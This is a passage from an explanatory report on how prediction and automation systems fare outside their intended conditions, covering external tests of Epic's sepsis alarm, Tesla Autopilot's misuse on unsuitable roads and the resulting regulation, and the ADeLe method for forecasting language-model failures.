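| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff first acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent under the first method and does no better than guessing under the last. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had acted before the patient met the formal criteria, so the choice of cut-off affects most of them.

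Part of the drop also occurs because a patient's record contains little information early in the stay. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that the Epic model depended partly on what clinicians already suspected, though the researchers could not say exactly how much.

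Patients also differ between hospitals, and Epic had developed the model on records from three healthcare organisations that did not include Michigan Medicine. In data from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), the original model's area under the curve ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine other hospitals. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals with the lowest figures, compared with 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Such patients probably have many abnormal results for reasons other than sepsis.

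Patel and colleagues pooled three studies with 922,754 stays and found that the original sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.65, well below Epic's range. They also found lower figures than Epic's for its models of hospital readmission and end-of-life care. But its model of general deterioration scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic's own results implied. A maker's figure can therefore be accurate, but a hospital could not have told from Epic's documents which of these figures were.

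### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a more complex type of model, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Epic developed it with a clinical definition of sepsis and reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86.

This time the independent results were similar. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each tuned the model first. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alarm threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

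| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The revised model beat the original at every site. Its area under the curve was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, a test the original had failed. The results fit Epic's argument about tuning but don't prove it, because Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time.

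At each of the four sites, at least 74% of alerts were false. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before staff had the result of a blood count, because the model is unreliable without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

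Results depend heavily on what the evaluator counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version of the revised model on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a hospital group near Boston. They first used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for the others. This gave an area under the curve of 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every correct one.

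The researchers then checked each hourly score against whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours. The area under the curve fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. This hourly method is closer to what a nurse sees, because the nurse has to respond to an alert without knowing whether a higher score will follow.

The two teams also reached different conclusions about muting, a setting that blocks further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the area under the curve dropped to 0.53. They suspect that an early false alarm often blocks a later, correct one. Their version of the alarm was untuned, so muting may reduce accuracy less elsewhere, but a hospital that plans to use muting should include it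 in the test.

According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

In 2021 Epic defended its openness by pointing out that customers could see the model's formula, inputs and accuracy figures. Epic chose at the time what to put in the documents containing this information, and Wong, Otles and colleagues objected that such documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed.

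The US government later set a minimum. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies record software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Under a 2023 rule known as HTI-1, developers who supplied predictive tools with certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes" from January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

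- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

The aim was to help hospitals understand a tool's capabilities and limitations before using it, according to Digital Health Insights. The EU gives nearly the same reason for requiring instructions for use.

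The American duty did not last long. In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 requirements for certified software and revise seven others. One revision would "fully remove" the source attributes, which ONC also calls the AI model card (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule of 26 October 2026 removes only 14 requirements, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as a significant retreat from the proposal. The final rule still removes the model card. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027.

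ONC argued that nobody had shown model cards to be clinically useful, and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also argues for deregulation in general, saying that developers would spend less time on compliance and more on what hospitals need, and that lower barriers to certification would bring in more competitors. ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for makers of record software, welcomed the rule in general terms.

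However, Mondaq's legal commentary *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* noted that the model card was one of the few federal transparency requirements for healthcare AI. Singh had called for more oversight of such tools in 2021.

The history of the sepsis alarm partly supports each side. Epic's customers had its accuracy figures long before any rule required them, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model anyway, so disclosure alone didn't prevent the problem. But a buyer who learned that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records could have suspected, even without running a test, that the figure would not apply. ONC's argument about usefulness is also weaker than it sounds, because the duty had been in force for less than a year when the agency proposed to remove it, which left researchers little time to show a benefit.

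Developers can still publish the information voluntarily, and a large hospital group can demand it in a contract. Smaller hospitals have less bargaining power and are also the least able to test a tool themselves.

### What a hospital can learn from its own test

A hospital can find the right threshold by testing the alarm locally. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A threshold of 37 would have caught fewer cases at Michigan, and a threshold of 14 would have caused more false alarms at Emory. Epic could not have put the right threshold for every hospital in a manual, because it depends on the hospital's patients and on how quickly its staff order tests. Epic gives customers a tool called a validation utility for checking the alarm locally.

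A hospital can also count how many alerts each nurse would receive per shift and how many would come before anyone had acted. The best time to do this is before launch, with the model running silently and calculating scores that staff don't see. Tufts tested the revised model this way. The four systems in the larger study could not, because they already depended on a sepsis alarm for patient care. An alert there may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts may have looked correct because they prompted these orders. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the launch, which suggests that the effect was small.

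A hospital's size is a harder limit, because measuring a sensitivity of around 60% to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 370 sepsis cases. At the 3.3% rate in the Tufts study, a hospital would need about 11,200 stays to see that many cases. Tufts had almost three times that number of stays in eleven weeks, but a hospital with 5,000 stays a year would need more than two years. Small hospitals could pool their results, but the differences between the nine hospitals show that a pooled figure may not fit any single hospital well.

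Testing also takes staff who know how to do it. In an editorial published with the 2021 test, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, and the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente urged hospitals to support data scientists for this work. They warned that hospitals might find more complex models impossible to check, and that developers would then have to publish more or share their code and data. ONC is now removing a disclosure requirement while hospitals are moving to a more complex model.

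None of these measurements shows whether patients do better. Epic names two hospital groups, Prisma and North Oaks, that had fewer sepsis deaths after adopting its tools, but other changes in care may have contributed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the original model did not get antibiotics to sepsis patients any sooner. A hospital could find out by switching the alarm on in a few randomly chosen wards first and comparing their treatment times and deaths with those in wards that don't have it yet.

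## Tesla Autopilot and the limits on where a driving system may be used

Tesla warned its customers not to use Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on roads with intersections. That warning was sound, unlike the accuracy figure Epic gave hospitals, which did not fit their patients. But customers could still turn Autopilot on there, and some of them died on such roads.

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. A domain might consist of motorways at up to 130 km/h, by day or night, without heavy rain or fog. For vehicles, the domain corresponds to the operating conditions described earlier, such as car A's straight and gently bending roads.

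The effect of leaving the domain depends on whether the person or the system is driving. The engineering association SAE sorts driving systems into levels. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct its mistakes. A Level 3 system drives itself within its domain, so the driver can look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no driver inside its domain. The NTSB, the US crash investigation board, told the Senate that from Level 3 upwards, the system is responsible for avoiding hazards in its domain. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so its driver is responsible everywhere, and the edge of the domain only marks where the driver should start to expect more mistakes.

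### The 2016 crash and the recommendation to block misuse

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning across a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. According to Axios' *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (2017), Autopilot did not detect the truck, and Tesla had not designed the car's collision-avoidance systems to recognise crossing traffic. Tesla had warned owners against using Autopilot on highways with occasional intersections, such as this one, but Autopilot still worked there at up to 90 miles an hour, as Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) reports. Autopilot was on for 37.5 minutes of the trip, and Brown had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, according to the broadcaster KQED.

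The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the system had "worked as designed", but that Tesla had designed it for limited tasks in limited surroundings. The board therefore recommended that manufacturers build in a safeguard to prevent drivers from using a system in conditions it was not designed for. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes the usual way of checking that drivers are paying attention, which is to monitor their contact with the steering wheel, as inadequate. Sumwalt thought that satellite positioning and maps could be used to enforce the limit on road types.

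The board can only make recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, had closed its first investigation of Autopilot in January 2017 without finding a defect. NHTSA reasoned that the system requires the driver's "continual and full attention" and noted that Tesla had changed Autopilot to switch off for the rest of a trip if the driver ignored its alerts. NHTSA took the driver's duty to pay attention as given, whereas the board asked whether the design made drivers likely to do so. The board also asked NHTSA to find a way to verify that manufacturers limit their systems to suitable conditions. Three years later, NHTSA (2020) was still responding to a repeat of that request.

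### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA changed its mind after a second investigation, prompted by crashes at scenes where first responders were working. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, its staff had reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types:

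| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The car hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car lost its grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

The second type is most relevant to the domain, because Tesla's recommendations excluded roads with poor grip. The first type, which included all 13 fatal crashes among the 467, is mainly about attention, but road type matters there too. In July 2023 a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck that was turning across a rural highway, and someone died. The crash was nearly identical to the one in Florida seven years earlier.

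For 109 of the collisions, investigators could determine how long the hazard was visible before impact. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these collisions, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so passing the checks was poor evidence that the driver was watching the road.

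The 82% figure covers only crashes and leaves out drivers who looked up and braked in time, so it does not measure how common inattention is among Autopilot users. NHTSA also did not establish whether Autopilot crashes more often than human drivers. Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA based its finding on how the crashes happened and on a comparison with rival products.

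In that comparison, Autopilot stood out for combining a powerful system with weak checks on the driver. In the rival cars NHTSA tested, the assistance paused when drivers adjusted the steering, then resumed. Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched its steering off, which discourages drivers from taking part. NHTSA also criticised the name, since rivals use more modest words such as "assist".

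NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do led to "foreseeable misuse", which is almost the same term the AI Act uses.

### Tesla's defence

The Washington Times (2024) reports that Tesla has long maintained that Autopilot is not self-driving and needs a fully attentive driver. On this view, Tesla states the limits in the manual and the warnings, and a driver who ignores them is responsible for the result. Tesla also said after the Florida investigation that Autopilot improves safety overall.

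This argument has some merit. The driver can see that a road is wet, and a system that worked only within a narrow domain might be unavailable where it would have prevented a crash. But preventing crashes is a separate matter from assigning blame for them, and a driver's mistake can be predictable even when the driver is to blame. Someone who has watched Autopilot steer correctly for weeks has little reason to remember a page of the manual at the next intersection, and automation bias makes it harder to stay alert. Tesla was better placed than its customers to know how often they drove on unsuitable roads, and it could change every car with a software update.

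### The recall and the doubts about it

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2.03 million cars in the United States that had Autopilot. It did not accept NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings, according to Electrek (2024). The remedy was a software update in five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers switch off the steering by accident while cruise control stays on | An optional setting that makes both switch off together |
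| Drivers can use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shutdowns |
| Warnings are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher (two models only) |

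The second row describes the same problem that the crash investigators raised in 2017. Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads other than highways. Instead, it chose to monitor drivers more closely on those roads, which leaves drivers to decide whether to follow the limit.

Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It had found 20 crashes, including all three types, in cars that already had the update. When its testers obscured the driver-facing camera, they could not detect any change in the timing of the first warnings after the update. The setting in the first row was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds use "in environments the system is not designed for" to the matters under review.

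Without the distance driven, twenty crashes are not enough to show that the recall failed, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. The inquiry appears to still be open. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure how people drive after the update.

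### Court, licensing and agency decisions in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 death in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had bent down for a dropped phone when his Tesla, on Autopilot, ran through a T-junction and struck a parked car and the couple beside it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but had chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. The jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The verdict suggests that a written limit on where a system may be used may not protect a manufacturer from liability if the manufacturer could have enforced that limit.

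In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading. It gave Tesla time to correct the marketing before any suspension of its licence, and dropped the threat of suspension in February 2026, after Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its marketing in California. A more modest name may lower drivers' expectations, but it does not change where the system will run.

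NHTSA is now investigating Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that also requires the driver's constant attention. It relies on cameras alone, which glare, fog or dust can blind. Since 2021 Tesla has had software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated its investigation of nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) finds that in the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and has reached the step that usually precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

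Reports of fatal crashes with Tesla's driver assistance switched on continue to emerge. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a car that left an interstate highway in Missouri. Tesla confirmed in its report to the government that driver assistance was on, but it redacted the report, making it harder for outsiders to judge whether the conditions were suitable.

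### How a car can enforce its own limits

UN Regulation 157 makes limits on use part of vehicle approval, rather than leaving them to a warning in a manual. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives the car along a motorway while the driver does something else. The regulation took effect in January 2021 for speeds of up to 60 km/h, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h. The United States does not take part in this system of vehicle approvals.

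Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the car has to enforce the limits itself, in roughly these steps:

1. The driver can switch the system on only if the car's checks succeed. The driver must be belted in and available, the sensors must work, and the road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.
2. While driving, the system watches for the end of its domain. It knows some endings in advance, such as the motorway exit on the route. Others come as a surprise, such as heavy rain, roadworks or missing lane markings.
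3. When it detects one, it asks the driver to take over. Any film or e-mail on the car's own screens disappears at that moment.
4. The system keeps driving while it waits and makes the warning more insistent within four seconds.
5. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car switches on its hazard lights, brakes gently and stops. Engineers call this a minimum risk manoeuvre.

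The system also checks continuously that the driver can still respond, using signs such as blinking or head movements. If the driver falls asleep, the system therefore starts the same sequence as it does for a motorway exit.

A Level 3 system must brake or swerve for obstacles by itself, even after it has alerted the driver to take over. The ten seconds are only for handing over the driving, and would be far too long for dealing with an obstacle. In 90 of the 109 Autopilot collisions that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds. Level 2 systems have to meet a much lower requirement, which is one reason manufacturers might prefer to sell systems that drivers must supervise.

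A separate UN rule for supervised systems, Regulation 171, sets minimum safety requirements for Level 2 assistance. It leaves responsibility with the driver and allows for systems that may not recognise every condition beyond their limits, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

### The 2026 rules for cars that drive themselves

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a much broader regulation for automated driving systems, including driverless ones. The regulation is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

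The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving. No fixed set of tests could establish that for every road in all weather. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's procedures for managing safety, its monitoring of cars in use, and a "safety case", which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough in its domain. This approach lets manufacturers describe very different domains, but an authority then has to judge the quality of an argument, much as an inspector under the AI Act would have to judge the software company's 12% limit.

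Moving a driving system to a new place raises the same problem that hospitals had with the sepsis alarm. A robotaxi company might describe its domain as dry city streets at up to 50 km/h and then want to expand to another city. Draft UN guidance would allow the expansion without a change to the domain if the company has considered local conditions. If traffic laws or driving habits differ from those the system has shown it can handle, the company must amend its safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

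China published a national standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it also requires a Level 3 car to bring itself to safety if the driver fails to take over.

### Testing at the edge of the domain

A built-in limit works only if the car can detect that it has reached the limit, whereas a written one relies on the driver to remember and follow it. Road type can be checked on a map before the driver switches the system on. Fog and glare are harder to detect because the car has to measure visibility with the same cameras that they impair. Tesla's visibility software was a kind of built-in limit, but in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it responded too late or not at all. Evaluators therefore have to test the capability to detect these limits separately from the driving.

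NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, is a good guide to what such a test should record. It asks which conditions the system recognises and drives through, which make it hand over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. For handovers, it asks how many seconds pass between the first sight of the obstruction, its detection, the alert and the moment the system gives up control. It also asks how far ahead the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

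The car keeps moving while it waits for the driver to take over. Suppose a lane-keeping system detects a fog bank 200 metres ahead and signals the driver to take over. The driver doesn't respond, so after ten seconds the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most that Regulation 157 normally allows for this manoeuvre. At 60 km/h, it stops after about 200 metres, at the edge of the fog. At 130 km/h, it needs 524 metres and so travels 324 metres into the fog. The regulation permits the car to slow down while it waits, but it will probably still spend some time in conditions it wasn't designed for. Evaluators therefore have to test the system a little way outside its domain as well as inside it.

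They must also count false alarms. Suppose the sun dazzles the cameras dangerously on one trip in 1,000, and the software detects this 95% of the time but also requests a handover on 2% of ordinary trips. In 100,000 trips, it will make 95 justified requests and 1,998 false ones, or about 21 false requests for each justified one. Drivers may start to ignore them, as nurses may ignore a sepsis alarm that is usually wrong. A manufacturer can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but the software will then miss more of the dangerous cases.

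To be 95% sure that a system misses fewer than 1% of fog banks, a tester needs about 300 runs without a miss. Testing three densities of fog at three speeds, by day and by night, makes 18 combinations, or 5,400 runs at 300 for each combination. Manufacturers will do most of these runs in simulation. The UN's parallel technical regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines virtual tests with tests on tracks and real roads. The track tests are needed partly to check the simulation, because simulated fog may not affect a camera the way real fog does.

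Testing will miss some conditions, which is why the new UN rules rely heavily on monitoring cars in use. That monitoring depends on manufacturers being able to find the relevant crashes in their own data. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported as a result.

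## ADeLe, a method that predicts where a language model will fail

A carmaker can describe the limits of a driving system in terms of roads, speed and weather, but a language model has no equally obvious operating conditions. The same model may answer a chemistry question, draft a complaint and check an invoice, and the user can't tell from the subject alone which of these it will get wrong. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Nature, April 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose rating how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Their method, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), uses these ratings to predict which questions a model will fail.

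### Forecasting whether an answer will be valid

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* provides the formal idea behind such methods. It separates the system's own task, such as answering a tax question, from the task of estimating whether the system's answer will be valid. "Valid" can mean correct, safe, fair or fast enough, depending on what matters. The estimate is a probability:

p(V | i, s, u)

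V stands for validity, i for the task, s for the system and u for the user. The user matters because the same output can be good enough for one person and not for another. A rough translation of a lease may help a tenant who wants the gist but mislead a lawyer who relies on the exact wording.

A predictor can make this estimate before the system runs, or afterward by checking the output, as content filters do. Checking the output is easier because it provides more information. But by then the user has paid for the run, and a system that acts on its own may already have done harm.

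Evaluators can compare predictors using the Brier score, a common penalty for bad forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If a model gets a question right on 70% of tries, the best possible forecast is 0.7. The penalty is then 0.09 when the model succeeds and 0.49 when it fails, or 0.21 on average. No predictor can get a lower average on that question, because the result of each try is partly chance.

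*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average penalty that any predictor of a chosen kind can reach. The result therefore depends on the kind of predictor chosen. A model that seems erratic when predictions are based only on question length may be fairly predictable when they are based on how much reasoning each question requires.

The paper also formally defines the validity envelope as the largest set of cases in which the system's average validity is at least a chosen level and the penalty for the forecasts is at most another chosen level. For example, an operator might require at least 95% correct answers and an average penalty of no more than 0.05.

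### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues took questions from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They rate each question on 18 scales:

| Group | What the scales cover |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11 scales) | Attention, understanding language, producing language, forming concepts, three kinds of critical thinking, understanding other minds, logic, numbers, space |
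| Knowledge (5 scales) | Natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences such as mathematics, social sciences and humanities, everyday life |
| Other sources of difficulty (2 scales) | How unusual the question is, and how long it would take a competent person |

The last two scales separate skill from other causes of success and failure. A model may get a common question right because it saw the answer in training. A question with ten easy sums is harder to get right than a question with one, though each sum takes no more skill.

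Another dimension, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options gets 75, because a random guess fails 75% of the time.

The 18 scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A written rubric describes every level and gives three examples. In a classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. This question might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for numbers.

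As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues took the rule from the knowledge scales, where the levels correspond roughly to stages of education from elementary school to graduate study, and then extended it to the other scales. They leave proper calibration to future work. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attempts this calibration by estimating what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly.

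Rating thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, apply the rubrics. They also removed questions with unclear wording or doubtful answers, and those on which two grading models disagreed. This left 16,108 questions and 289,944 ratings.

### From answers to an ability level

The next step is to run a model on all the questions and draw a curve for each scale:

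1. Choose a scale, such as knowledge of natural sciences, and keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers at each level.
3. Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve through these shares, with an extra point that assumes no success at all at level 20.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability as the demand level at which its chance of success is 0.5, assuming that all other demands are lower. In practice, they calculate it from the area under the curve, which usually gives the same number.

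For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, step 1 leaves 3,785 questions about natural sciences, and the model's ability comes out at 4.3. This means that it answers about half the questions at level 4.3 correctly, more than half at lower levels and less than half at higher levels.

How many more or fewer depends on how steep the curve is. The two invented models below both have an ability of 4.3:

| Demand level | Chance of success, steep curve | Chance of success, flat curve |
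|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 66% |
| 4 | 71% | 54% |
| 5 | 11% | 41% |

A user could safely give the first model questions up to level 3, but the second model has no comparable safe range, even though both have the same ability level. Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the curves for attention were steep and those for social sciences were the least informative. Anyone who publishes an ability profile should therefore include the curves.

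Unlike an average score, the ability level does not depend on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. If an evaluator repeated each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, that score would fall below 40%, but the share of correct answers at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would the ability level.

### Comparing abilities with demands

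*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, illustrates the comparison with four abilities instead of 18. In its example, a system has abilities (1,2,4,2) and a question has demands (0,4,1,0).

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
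| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The forecast is that the model will fail, because its second ability is two levels below what the task demands. Comparing averages would give the opposite forecast, since the model's abilities average 2.25 and the task's demands average only 1.25. The example assumes that a strong ability cannot make up for a weak one.

For the model to be likely to succeed, the developer would have to raise the second ability well above 4, or the user would have to ask an easier question. Raising the ability to 4 would only match the question's demand, which gives a 50% chance of success.

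The full method can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another. Its abilities in numbers, logic and forming concepts were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions in the first benchmark had demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while those in the second had demands of about 4 and sometimes 5. Someone who saw only one of the scores could have greatly overestimated or underestimated the model's mathematical ability.

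### The assessor and its record

To make forecasts, Zhou and colleagues mostly use a second tool, which they call an assessor. It is a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. It takes a question's 18 demand levels and its guessability, and returns the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. Each model has its own assessor, trained on that model's past successes and failures. The assessors cover only part of the formal idea because they don't take the user into account.

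The researchers measured the assessor's discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is how well the assessor ranks the questions a model gets right above those it gets wrong, measured by the area under the curve, as for the sepsis alarm. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and the actual success rates. A good assessor needs high discrimination as well as low calibration error. If a model is right 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% for every question is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which questions to ask it.

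| Questions in the test | Area under the curve | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks the assessor had seen | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

These figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Small models were harder to predict. The best result on familiar tasks was 0.88, for GPT-4o.

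Zhou and colleagues compared the assessor with two black-box predictors, which work from the text of the question and give no readable reasons. One used a standard numerical summary of the words, and the other was an eight-billion-parameter language model trained for the purpose. On familiar tasks, the language model ranked questions about as well as the assessor, but its calibration error was 4 points. On new tasks, the language model scored 0.79 and the word-summary predictor scored 0.74. Both lost much more accuracy than the assessor on new benchmarks.

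On new tasks, the assessor leads the better rival by only 0.02, so its stronger advantages there are that it is faster to train and test and that an evaluator can see which demands led to a forecast of failure. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training and testing the assessor took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the language model needed around 300 hours on a graphics processor.

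The drop from 0.84 on familiar benchmarks to 0.75 on new ones matters more in practice, since a deployer's own requests will rarely resemble a published benchmark. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to their test questions, which leave out many combinations of demands. They expect a broader set of questions to make forecasts as accurate for new benchmarks as for familiar ones, but they have not yet shown this.

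*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used the ratings to choose small samples of benchmark questions. With 0.25% of the questions in a well-known collection, it estimated models' full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. This is some independent evidence that the ratings capture real differences between questions, though predicting a total score is easier than predicting a single answer.

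### A rule for rejecting questions

An operator can use the forecasts to set a reject rule, so that the model answers only when its predicted chance of success is high enough and other questions go to a person. Zhou and colleagues propose this as one use of their assessors, and the earlier GPT-3 experiment described at the start tested a simple version.

An invented example shows the trade-off. A company's help desk receives 1,000 questions, and its model would answer 700 correctly. The assessor sorts them into four groups, and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated:

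| Predicted chance of success | Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |

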